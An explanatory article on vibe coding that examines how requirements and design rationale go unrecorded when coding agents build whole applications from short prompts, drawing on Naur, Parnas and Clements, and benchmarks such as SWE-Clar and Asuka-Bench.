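# Building whole software projects from loosely specified prompts: what is lost when requirements and design reasons are not written down

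## What it means to delegate a whole project to a prompt

Vibe coding is building software by describing a program in ordinary language and having a large language model write it and revise it on request. In the strict sense of the term, the person judges the program by trying it out, without reading the code. People now make complete applications this way, with a login page, a database and a public web address, from a few sentences.

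A short request leaves most of the program open. Suppose a volunteer at a tool library, a club that lends drills and ladders to its members, types: "Build a web app where our members can log in, see which tools are free and reserve them." This prompt is underspecified because several quite different programs would satisfy it, and the club would accept only some of them. It does not specify whether a member may see who has the ladder now, what happens when a drill comes back late and the next borrower is already waiting, or who can read the list of members. The finished program will still do something in each case. Any behaviour that the prompt did not state, and that could reasonably have been different, is an implicit assumption in the code.

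Software engineers have traditionally dealt with such gaps by writing things down.

### What a software project writes down

A requirement states what the software must do or a limit it must stay within. For example, one requirement for the tool library might be "A member can reserve a tool for at most seven days." Requirements let the people who want the software and the people who build it discover their disagreements before anyone writes code.

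Functional requirements describe what the software does, such as listing tools or taking reservations. Constraints limit how it may do those things. "Only volunteers can see members' phone numbers" is a security and privacy constraint, and "the tool list opens within two seconds on an ordinary phone" is a speed constraint. "The club can erase a former member's data on request" reflects a duty in European data protection law. People who judge software by using it usually notice a missing function at once, because there is no button to press, but they often overlook a missing constraint. An app that sends every member's phone number to every visitor's browser can look exactly like one that keeps the numbers private, and auditors have found live applications that expose personal data to anyone.

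In practice, requirements and technical instructions are harder to separate. In *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) work through a prompt for a weather app. It includes a function, showing the current weather in a given city, and constraints (they call them quality requirements), such as that the app be fast, reliable, safe and accessible. They recommend stating such qualities as measurable criteria, but their example does so only partly. The app should retry when the network fails and should work with a keyboard and a screen reader, but it need only load "quickly". The same prompt names the technologies to use and includes an instruction to keep the API key, a kind of password for the weather service, on the server. Chakraborty and Steghöfer class that instruction as a detail of the solution, and they found a similar mixture of requirements and technical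 choices in most of 120 developers' prompts from 2023. The instruction could also be called a security constraint, since any visitor can copy a key stored in the browser, but the prompt doesn't give that reason.

A specification describes the intended behaviour precisely enough for someone to check the code against it. "Members can reserve tools" is too loose for that. "If two members ask for the same tool on overlapping dates, the app accepts the earlier request and offers the other member the next free date" is precise enough, because a tester can make two overlapping requests and see whether the app does this.

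The architecture of a program is its large-scale structure, which includes its parts, what each part does and how data moves between them. An architectural decision is a choice about that structure that is hard to change later, such as the database, the division into parts or the login system. For the tool library, such decisions might be to keep all reservations in one central database and to have members log in through a link that the app emails to them. A written account of the architecture helps a newcomer work out which parts a change will affect.

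None of this explains why the club chose a central database. Engineers call the reasons for a design choice its design rationale, which includes the alternatives they turned down and the facts they relied on. The usual place for it is a decision record, a short dated note, kept with the code, that gives one decision with its context, alternatives and consequences. (Programmers often call it an ADR, for architecture decision record.) The tool library's could be three sentences long:

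"12 March. We keep reservations in a database instead of in the shared spreadsheet because two volunteers often edit at the same time and have twice lent out the same drill. The drawback is that we need a new screen for corrections. We should reconsider if we go back to one volunteer per shift."

Someone who takes over the app two years later can check whether the club still has two volunteers on a shift. Without the note, they would find a database and have to guess whether anything depended on it. Many human teams write few such notes or let them become outdated, but a colleague can usually still ask the person who made the choice.

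### From a few sentences to a running application

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that supplies the model's context, tools and rules. The harness lets the model read and edit files, run commands and test its work over many steps. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes such agents as able to plan a task, run commands and change several files with little human input.

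In the tool library's case, the volunteer's sentence is the prompt. Before passing it to the model, the harness typically adds standing instructions, a description of the available tools and relevant files from the project. These additions may include an instruction file, which is a text file such as AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads before it starts work. The prompt and these additions together are the context. The model's only other sources are its general training and anything it looks up while working, and neither is likely to cover the habits of one particular club. This lack of information is worse in a greenfield project, meaning software built new rather than a change to an existing system, because there is no older code from which the agent could infer what the club wants.

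Next, the agent plans the work by splitting it into pieces, perhaps a table of tools, a table of members, a login page and a calendar. It either shows the user the plan or simply starts. It makes several architectural decisions at this point, often within the first minutes. The agent then creates the files, installs ready-made libraries and starts the application to see whether it runs. It may also write tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected, and when one fails it edits the code and tries again. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same short prompt, the tests check the code against the agent's own reading of that prompt, so a wrong guess about late returns can pass every test.

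Deployment puts the application on a server where other people can reach it. The volunteer tries it, notices something wrong and types another message. Siddeeq and colleagues describe this process as a loop of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement.

A project built this way leaves behind the code and a chat log. The log holds the user's messages and the model's replies, and in some tools also the commands that the agent ran. In September 2026, Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds applications through chat, described an event log behind its chats that borrows from Git, the standard program for keeping the history of code. Even a very complete log can be a poor record of decisions, because it follows the order of the conversation, mixes abandoned ideas with settled ones, and contains a reason only where the user or the model happened to state one.

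### The term "vibe coding"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (O'Toole, 2025, *Word*). *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Karpathy cheerfully describes a way of programming that lets him "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading the diffs, which show the changed lines, and pasted error messages back without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

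Programmers began to argue about the limits of the practice within weeks. In early March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recommended it for prototypes but thought it failed to produce maintainable code for production, where developers are accountable for their work. Later that month, Willison (2025) published a reply in which Karpathy himself wrote that he rarely followed the practice fully. More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

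Merriam-Webster listed "vibe coding" in March 2025, and Collins made it the word of the year. By May 2026 Fowler, a long-standing writer on software design, was complaining that many people used the term for almost any programming in which a model writes the code. He proposes calling it "agentic programming" when programmers let a model write all the code but review the result and care about its internal structure. He would reserve "vibe coding" for disposable software used by its author or by a small group who understand the risks.

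To handle the ambiguity of "vibe coding", Siddeeq and colleagues define it at two levels. The minimum definition requires that the developer state intent mainly in natural language and that one or more language models generate the code and keep revising it as the developer steers with further messages. It does not specify how closely anyone reviews the code. The strict definition, which follows Karpathy, adds that the developer does little or no line-by-line review and accepts or rejects the output mainly by how it behaves. The boundary was hard to apply even with written rules. Two of the reviewers independently sorted sources found in 2026 by whether they dealt directly with vibe coding. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.37 under the first rule and 0.79 under the final one, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A finding about "vibe coding" can therefore concern people who never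 open a file or people who read every change, and it is worth checking which before drawing conclusions from it.

For the question of what goes unrecorded, it helps to separate three cases.

In *one-prompt* delegation, the user sends a single request and keeps the result. The agent decides everything the request left open, and nobody corrects its decisions. This is the most complete form of delegation, but strictly speaking it falls outside even the minimum definition, which includes further steering by the user.

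Karpathy described prompting for many rounds without reading the code. Users who work this way tend to state requirements late, as complaints. For example, the volunteer sees that someone has booked the ladder until Christmas and asks for a seven-day limit, and that requirement is now somewhere in the middle of the chat. But users can only ask for fixes to problems they notice, and nobody using the calendar will notice that the app sends phone numbers to the browser.

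In supervised agent work, a person reads the plan and the changes, and can object to the choice of database before the rest of the program depends on it. Supervision can be as light as a glance at the diff or as thorough as the structured validation, with tests and human review, that Siddeeq and colleagues place at the far end of their range. It does not produce a record by itself, because a reviewer can approve a sound choice without writing down why it was sound.

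### How common whole-application building is

The clearest figures come from the companies that sell the service. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that people created more than 60 million projects on the platform between its launch in November 2024 and 12 August 2026. In November 2026, the company's head of growth, Elena Verna, put the pace at 1.2 million new projects a week in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026). At that rate, people would create about as many projects in a year as they did in the first 21 months.

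A project in this count need not be a finished application, and Lovable does not say how many are still in use. Some clearly are, since Verna counts more than a billion visits a month to applications built on the platform. In Lovable's survey of its users, nearly 8 in 10 were building a business or side project that they hoped would earn money, and more than a third of those already had revenue. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reported in June that 80% of these builders are non-technical by the company's own account, so most of them could not review the code, or at least not easily.

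It is harder to tell how often professional programmers delegate whole projects to prompts. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that nearly 72% of developers in a large mid-2025 survey said generating entire applications from prompts was not part of their professional work. Agents have spread quickly since then. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using them daily at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. On GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures given in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request can be anything from a two-line repair to a whole new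 application, so these figures show that agents write a great deal of code but not how often professionals hand over an entire project.

Survey answers about trust suggest that many professionals are closer to supervising AI than to delegating whole projects to it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about how far they trust AI output chose "when I can easily verify the output", and only about 7% trusted it for important work decisions. A tool-library volunteer can verify that the reserve button works, but probably lacks the knowledge to verify who can read the members' table, and may not realize that they lack it.

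### What can go missing

Delegating a whole project in this way puts three things at risk. The most obvious is requirements. The club would have said that phone numbers are private if anyone had asked, but the prompt did not mention them, so the agent guessed. The second is architecture, which can go unexamined. The agent picks a database and a login system early on, the application works, and nobody weighs the choice until it has become hard to change. The third is a reviewable record of the reasons, which may be missing even when the agent guessed right and chose well. Without that record, the next person or agent to change the program cannot tell which features the club needs and which arose by chance in the original conversation.

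## The theoretical case: what code cannot say about its own purpose

Unwritten requirements do harm only if a model makes many choices for the user and gets some wrong without anyone noticing. For unwritten design reasons to do harm, a later reader must need them and be unable to work them out from the code. Neither condition obviously holds, and there are good objections to both.

### Counting the choices a prompt leaves open

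*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines implicit assumptions precisely enough to count them. An assumption is implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one other choice would also have satisfied the prompt but led to a meaningfully different program. Wu considers a program meaningfully different if it behaves differently on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out, so trivial choices such as variable names are not counted.

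Wu's main example is a request for "a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token". A typical model answers it in fewer than a dozen lines, and those lines contain five assumptions:

- The program scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can easily defeat.
- The session token, which shows that a user has logged in, is a plain random identifier that never expires.
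- After three failed attempts the program simply raises an error.
- It keeps its sessions in working memory, so a restart logs everyone out.
- It looks through its entries one at a time, which gets slower as their number grows.

Someone who tries the login page will see it work in spite of all five.

To count such choices, Wu assembled 180 small Python tasks. Of these, 150 came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming exercises, and Wu wrote the other 30 with deliberate gaps. The programs average about 11 lines. They contain 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 each, and every program has at least two.

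The count is rough. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drew up the lists, and two developers, including Wu, checked only those for the 30 new tasks. They agreed that 110 of the 111 entries were genuine. About a fifth of all entries concern performance, which fits the definition loosely because it often affects only a program's speed. Only eight concern data storage and five security, all in the 30 new tasks, because textbook exercises rarely store or protect anything. A complete application does both constantly, so the average of 3.8 is a poor basis for estimating how many assumptions a whole project contains.

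Wu also tested whether GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite could find the assumptions from the prompt and the finished code. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of listed assumptions a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The larger Qwen model and DeepSeek together reached 0.82 when they only had to name the right category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when they had to identify the decision itself. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on the stricter measure, but against lists it had written itself. A simple program that read only the comments in the code scored 0.08, so the comments hardly ever recorded these decisions.

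Storage and security choices were the hardest to find. In one case, a model overlooked that a program stored its user records only in memory. In another, a model reported that login tokens expired after an hour when nothing in the code made them expire. All four models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can list what the code assumes, and recovering why someone made those choices is harder.

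### A booking site for a clinic

Suppose the owner of a small physiotherapy clinic types, "Build a booking site for my clinic with online payment." The table lists ten of the decisions this sentence leaves open.

| Open decision | Two reasonable choices | Would the owner notice by trying the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Do patients need an account? | A password; just a name and email address | Yes |
| When do patients pay? | In full when booking; a deposit first | Yes |
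| How long is an appointment? | Always 30 minutes; depends on the treatment | Yes |
| What does a late cancellation cost? | Nothing; the full price within 24 hours | Only by cancelling a test booking |
| How long does the site hold a slot during payment? | 5 minutes; 15 minutes | Only by leaving a payment unfinished |
| Who gets a slot that two patients want at once? | The first to select it; the first to pay | No, if she tests alone |
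| What if the payment succeeds but the booking fails to save? | An automatic refund; an alert to staff | No |
| Who can read a patient's reason for visiting? | All staff; only the treating therapist | No, if she tests with her own login |
| How long does the site keep former patients' records? | Forever; for a fixed period | No |
| Does the site make backup copies? | None; one every night | Not until it loses data |

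The owner will discover the first three in a few minutes but will need a deliberate experiment to find the next two. One person's ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the last five.

An agent can be right about nearly every such decision and still usually get something wrong. Suppose a site involves 20 decisions, and the agent has a 0.95 probability of matching the owner's wish on each, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 match is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. These inputs are invented for illustration, and the real values will vary with the model and the request.

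Treating the choices as independent is a simplification. An agent that assumes a large hospital instead of a three-room practice may get the accounts, staff permissions and cancellation rules wrong together. If errors cluster, more sites will have no errors, and the rest will have more errors each. In the extreme case, where all 20 choices are either right or wrong together, the chance of a perfect site is 0.95. The average is one wrong choice per site either way. The choices also differ in difficulty and importance, which a single probability does not reflect.

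Testing helps with errors the owner can notice. If she can notice ten of the 20 decisions and has every mistake among them corrected, the probability that everything matches rises from 0.36 to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Further testing of the same kind cannot raise it, because she cannot notice mistakes in the other ten. Good results on the visible cases may also fail to predict results on the rest. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, runs that ended development with a score of 90 or above delivered agents that averaged 9.9 on held-out cases.

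### One number, several possible reasons

Suppose the clinic's site holds a slot for 15 minutes while a patient pays. The code for this may be a single line that sets HOLD_MINUTES to 15. The hold is that long because some patients have to approve the payment in their bank's app, and the slowest payments take 12 minutes. Six months later, the owner complains that slots look taken when nobody has booked them. A new agent session finds the number, finds no reason given for it, and changes it to 5. All the tests pass. The next patient who takes nine minutes to pay is charged for an appointment that the site has already given to someone else.

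Reading the code more carefully would not have helped. The line would look the same if the first agent had copied the number from a tutorial, or if the receptionist had asked for a quarter of an hour. But which changes are safe depends on why the number was chosen. If it came from a tutorial, it can safely become 5, but if it depends on slow payments, it has to stay above 12 unless the bank speeds up. A comment such as "must exceed the slowest payment, 12 minutes in March" would have prevented the mistake.

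The computer scientist Peter Naur made a much more general version of this argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He holds that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world and why it is the way it is. The programmer can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

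Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler. One group had written a good one, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, extensive documentation and the first group's personal advice. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

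For Naur, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes clear only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. On this view, many vibe-coded applications have never been alive, because nobody has held their theory. The clinic's owner, for example, knows the clinic but has not read the code, and the agent that worked on the code for a few sessions knew little about the clinic. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) applies the same idea to code written by models, arguing that the source does not capture how a program relates to its world or why it is structured as it is.

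Naur is an awkward source to cite in favour of written records, because he had little faith in them. The second group had excellent documents and still went wrong. He thought that nobody could fully express a theory in words, and that rebuilding one from documentation alone was "strictly impossible". If he is right, decision records alone will not give a new developer the theory behind the clinic's site either. But his cases support a weaker claim, that documents did not teach a new team to extend a compiler gracefully, which takes judgement about a whole design. They do not rule out that a sentence about 12-minute payments could stop someone from choosing 5. They are also only two anecdotes about large systems (the other is industrial monitoring software of about 200,000 lines), and Naur himself limits his conclusion to "certain kinds of large programs".

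In a more recent challenge from the opposite direction, Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that code is an unusually good medium for knowledge because a machine can check what it contains. In his simplified radiotherapy example, a program stores a treatment machine's measured output as a constant, with the measurement date in a comment. A test measures the output again and fails if the machine has drifted. The clinic could similarly test the hold time against the slowest payment of the past month. That test would have stopped the second agent and, unlike a comment, would keep working after the 12-minute figure went out of date.

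This answer works well wherever the reason is a fact that a program can measure, though someone still has to know the reason to write the test. Much of what a decision record contains cannot be executed, such as the owner's dislike of deposits or an alternative that she considered and rejected. Monperrus also draws on Ryle and describes an executable medium as know-how in a form that runs. The clinic's code has that know-how, since it can hold a slot and release it. But Ryle's notion of a theory, as Naur uses it, also includes the ability to justify what one does, and a number in a file does not provide a justification.

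### Reconstructing the record, and the case for prototypes

It would be unfair to compare vibe coding with the ideal of settling every requirement and then deriving a design from them. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements say that nobody has ever built a system that way. The people who commission software do not know exactly what they want, builders learn important details only as they work, and outside changes overturn earlier decisions.

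"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" advises designers to write the documents that a rational process would have produced and to correct them whenever the design changes. The paper compares this to how mathematicians publish a polished proof without the tortuous route by which they found it. Unlike such a proof, the documents should record the alternatives that the designers rejected, with the reasons. They should also mark where information is missing.

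Several of Parnas and Clements's arguments apply to coding agents with little change. They say one purpose of a requirements document is to avoid "making requirements decisions accidentally while designing the program", since programmers often do not know the field they are writing for. They complain that most such documents leave out what should happen when something fails, so the programmer has to choose. The clinic's payment that goes through without a booking is one such failure. Chat logs also have the defect they criticize in "stream of consciousness" documentation, where each fact appears wherever the writer happened to think of it and later readers cannot find it.

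The requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft, is some evidence that writing requirements down is worth the effort, because testers and maintainers were still using it years after the software entered service. But it is a single favourable example, from a demonstration that the method's proponents ran themselves, and a navy has more resources for documentation than a clinic does.

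The best objection is that a prototype reveals requirements that nobody could have written down. The clinic's owner may not realize that she wants to take a deposit until she sees the site charge a new patient the full price. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a qualitative study of vibe coding, connects this conversational way of building with exploratory programming, in which the goals develop along with the program. Even *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), which is about replacing improvisation with specifications in large companies, accepts that vibe coding is a real innovation for prototypes, learning and experiments.

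The objection defeats any demand for complete requirements before work begins, but Parnas and Clements had already given that up. It is a much weaker argument against recording requirements as they emerge. When the owner asks for a deposit, she has discovered a requirement that can be written down in one line. Without that record, later rounds of changes can undo earlier ones, and *Good Vibrations?* warns that repeated changes without systematic specification or testing can drift and compound errors. People also learn from a prototype only about what it shows them, so the owner could click through the site for a week without forming a view on backups.

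A novice may also be the wrong person to write the specification, since hers may be worse than an agent's defaults. If the agent asks her how to store passwords, her answer is unlikely to improve on the method most specialists would choose, and it may override that method. People differ in how well they can direct a model. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) found that people with higher achievement in computer science and better writing skills do better at building software without reading the code.

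This objection seems right for decisions on which specialists agree, provided the defaults are good, unlike the MD5 passwords in Wu's example. But however skilled an agent is in general, it cannot supply the clinic's 12-minute payments or its rule about who may read a patient's notes. In the earlier calculation, the probability of a match may be close to 1 for password storage but not much above one half for a local rule. Parnas and Clements thought users "rarely equipped" to write requirements, so they sensibly had developers draft the document and users review it. An agent could do the drafting by listing its guesses in plain language, and the owner could correct the few she knows to be wrong.

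### Debt, and software that nobody needs to keep

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of debt by where the damage lies. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the loss of shared understanding among the people responsible for a system. Intent debt is the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult.

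Storey gives the example of a student team in an entrepreneurship course she taught. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking the product in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written the reasons down.

On the clinic's site, two copies of the code that checks for free slots would be technical debt. If nobody could explain how a failed payment affects the calendar, that would be cognitive debt, and the missing note about slow payments would be intent debt. The distinction is useful because coding agents affect the three differently. An agent can quickly merge the two copies and explain to a newcomer how the payment code works, but it cannot recover the 12 minutes from files that never mentioned them. Storey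 therefore recommends recording intent when people make the decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Her model organises the problem but does not measure it. One stalled student team does not show how often teams stall, or that notes would have kept this one from stalling.

Storey reports the main objections to her argument. Some practitioners think it does not matter how a system reached its present state, because people can reconstruct whatever they need to know. Others see taking on debt as a strategy. Her students had good reason to want quick feedback on their ideas, and a team that abandons an idea after a month never has to deal with the consequences of the debt.

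A record is worth writing when it takes less effort than the loss it might prevent, multiplied by the chance that anyone will need it. This is why disposable software can go without one. For a page that picks teams for one Saturday football match, both the loss and the chance are close to zero, so a decision record would be a waste of time.

The argument is stronger for design reasons than for requirements. Nobody will maintain a site that runs for one weekend, so nobody will miss its design rationale. But the site can still leak every visitor's phone number, so a privacy requirement matters even if the code will be thrown away. People also misjudge what is disposable. A prototype of the clinic's site stops being a prototype when the first real patient books through it, which can happen without anyone deciding it. Most of the Lovable users who answered the company's survey hoped to earn money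 from what they were building, which suggests that they did not mean to throw it away.

### What a late correction costs

The economic argument for settling requirements early is that errors cost more to correct later. Berry (2025), in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, illustrates this with a story from his university course in which a boss tells the programmers to start coding while he finds out what the customer wants. Suppose the first version costs C, 10% of its code turns out to be wrong, and correcting code costs ten times as much as writing it correctly the first time. The corrections then cost 10 × 0.1 × C = C, which doubles the total cost.

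Berry then extends the argument to language models. People who correct a model's code must first study a program that none of them wrote, so he expects them to spend significantly more on corrections than they would on their own code. He presents this as a hypothesis and says it is hard to test, because an affordable experiment would use programs too small to be realistic and no company will build a large system several times for research. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some of it comes from people who found the same tools excellent for prototypes.

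The factor of ten is the weakest part of the argument. It is the median of a table of estimates, nine rows of which come from an older NASA compilation. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the sources of those nine rows and found that only one, a 1981 book by Barry Boehm, relied on real project data. Several of the others were fictitious examples.

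Menzies and colleagues also examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The median time to fix a requirements error was 13 minutes if the team found it while reviewing the requirements, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. The times varied so much that these differences were not statistically significant. Berry does include newer studies with real data, and one from Bosch puts the factor for errors found during coding at about 5. With that factor, his 10% of wrong code would add half to the cost instead of doubling it, and with a factor of 2.5 it would add a quarter. Berry also applies the estimates to the cost of writing the code, although they compare the cost of fixing an error late with the cost of fixing it early.

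The 171 projects are a poor match for vibe coding, though, because their teams were trained in a disciplined process with planning and inspections, and removed 44% of their defects before they began to code. The data also cover only the work before delivery. A clinic owner who inspects nothing will find hidden errors after delivery, if at all. By then the harm they have done may be greater than the work of fixing them. For example, an agent can restrict access to patients' notes in a minute, but strangers may already have read them.

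Cheap code generation strengthens the case against worrying about early mistakes. If a new version costs a few dollars, it may be easier to replace a bad program than to understand it. Naur and Berry both recommend starting again over patching, and they had expensive human programmers in mind. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), an existing agent built a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. Monperrus concludes that the specification should be kept, since the code is "regenerable at any time".

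That conclusion depends on having the 926 words. If the clinic's owner regenerates her site from her original ten-word sentence, the agent makes all 20 decisions again, including the ones she tested and corrected last time. Her request for a deposit is lost unless someone copied it out of the old chat. The new program must also work with the appointments and payments already in the old database, because the clinic cannot regenerate those.

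## Benchmarks that withhold requirements

The clinic example used invented probabilities, but researchers can measure something similar by writing a complete set of requirements, showing a coding agent only part of it, and testing the finished software against the whole set. The hidden requirements stand in for what a user wants but does not type. If the same agent does better on the same jobs when it sees all the requirements, the missing information explains the difference.

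### A hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to commissioning a whole project. The team, from two universities and the freelance marketplace Upwork, started with 122 Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 and involved at least eight milestones and 20 messages. They kept 100 jobs for new software and dropped those that needed the client's own accounts or that tests could not judge objectively, such as design work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, extracted the requirements critical to delivery from each original request and the conversation that followed. Two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the results. The 100 jobs have 512 such requirements, between three and seven each.

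In the standard procedure, the coding agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace with starter files and data. A second model, which has the complete requirements, plays the client and answers the agent's questions. The agent can ask any number of questions, then writes the software without further contact. Acceptance tests check every requirement, and a job counts as passed only if all its tests pass. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers one question about each requirement, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The copy that writes the code doesn't see these questions, because they could contain hints.

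Li and colleagues also ran two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, on all 100 jobs without client contact, and again with the complete written requirements from the start.

| What the agent had | Luna: jobs passed | Luna: requirements met | GLM Flash: jobs passed | GLM Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and workspace only | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
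| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Luna failed 94 jobs without client contact and 25 when it had complete requirements in writing. Those 25 were evidently hard to program, so missing information accounts for about 69 of the 94 failures. Asking questions recovered 43 of those 69 for Luna, and 34 of 66 for GLM Flash. Luna's gains are large compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is 33 to 53 points for its gain from questions and 14 to 37 points for its further gain from complete requirements.

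The share of requirements met can replace the invented 0.95 in the clinic calculation. A job has about five requirements. If Luna met each one independently with a probability of 0.375, it would pass 0.375⁵ of the jobs, or less than 1%, but it passed 6%. With complete requirements, the same calculation gives 0.932⁵, or about 70%, and Luna passed 75%. Errors therefore cluster in some jobs, but not enough to stop small chances of error from adding up.

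Li and colleagues tested nine models using the standard procedure, and the models passed between 39% and 67% of the jobs. GPT-6 Astra passed the most, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. That lead is well within the margin of error, and Astra had also helped to prepare the jobs and tests, which may have favoured it. Astra met 88.5% of the requirements overall, but it missed at least one in about a third of the jobs.

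Agents sometimes learned a requirement and explained it correctly, but wrote code that failed its tests. This happened for between 6% and 8% of all requirements with each model. In one job, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error for malformed historical data and return an empty result for a valid but empty history. But its code converted any input into a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list. The program then returned an empty result instead of reporting an error.

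### What the 6% means

A program can fail an automatic test and still be acceptable to the client, so the 6% is not the share of short prompts that lead to acceptable software. An automatic test depends on how the program is started, what form its input takes and what its output looks like. Li and colleagues fixed these details in advance, and the agent could learn them only from the workspace or from the client. For example, if a test sends a refund request to an address ending in "/refunds" and the agent has built a working refund system at "/returns", the test fails, although a client who clicked the refund button would see nothing wrong. Some of the 94 failures are probably of this kind, but Li and colleagues do not report how many.

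The requirement questions are some evidence that the agents also did not know what the client wanted. Luna scored 41.4% on them without client contact and 93.1% with complete requirements. However, the model that graded the answers considered the agreed interface as well as the behaviour, so these scores do not separate the two problems either. The starter workspace, on the other hand, helped the agents by giving them clues that a person typing one sentence into an app builder would not supply.

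The comparison also used two of the weaker models, GLM Flash and Luna, which came last and tied for seventh among the nine models tested under the standard procedure. Each cost about ten cents per job, while Astra cost $5.39. A stronger model might infer more from the files and guess more of the conventional interface details, so it could score well above 6% without client contact.

The 49% figure has a different weakness because it depends on an unusually good simulated client. The client has all the requirements from the start and never changes them, and a supervising model checks each reply before it reaches the coding agent. The supervisor sent back drafts for 561 of the 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those drafts were wrong, even though the client model had been given the correct answer.

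In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Where a client had changed a requirement, the benchmark kept only the final version. The simulated client is less helpful than many real ones because it answers only focused questions and refuses to give the whole list of requirements. By the end of the agents' questioning, it had fully disclosed an average of 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

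Li and colleagues also let the agents keep asking questions while they wrote the code. This lowered Luna's pass rate from 49% to 26% and GLM Flash's from 39% to 13%. The agents also gave worse answers about the requirements at the end. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused assumptions they had abandoned with current requirements. If so, vibe coding may have the same problem, because most of its requirements arrive as corrections to something that already exists.

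### Correcting a first version

Correction looks much more effective in a different experiment. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents vague requests for 50 web projects, such as a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts. A hidden document contains the details, including a rule that customers cannot order out-of-stock products. After the coding agent builds the site, a second agent tries it in a browser, and a language model turns the failures into written feedback for the next round.

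The six models tested this way in the Claude Code harness scored 9 to 18 points lower on their first version, built from the vague request, than on a version built in one attempt from the full document. By the third round, every model scored 8.7 to 26.6 points higher than it had with the full document. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 68.1% with the full document. From the vague request, it scored 55.7% in the first round and 89.4% in the third, and it reached 100% when Wang and colleagues allowed it eight rounds.

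These results suggest that building something and correcting it can work better than writing everything down first. But the comparison is biased towards correction, because the agents with the full document had only one attempt and no feedback. The feedback also comes from tests based on the hidden document, and the same tests determine the final score. The simulated user can therefore check unusual cases and report faults that a clinic owner clicking through her site would often miss. The sites also run entirely in the browser with made-up data, so the agents never have to decide who can read a real database.

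The modest loss in the first round also helps to interpret the 6% from SWE-Clar. A browser agent can find the shopping cart wherever the coding agent has put it, so the coding agent does not have to guess exact addresses and field names. The usual features of a shopping site are also easy to guess. Wang and colleagues give partial credit for incomplete projects too, but that cannot explain the whole difference, since Luna lost about 56 points even on the share of individual requirements met. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to interfaces and how much to the peculiar wishes of individual clients, because the two benchmarks differ in so many ways.

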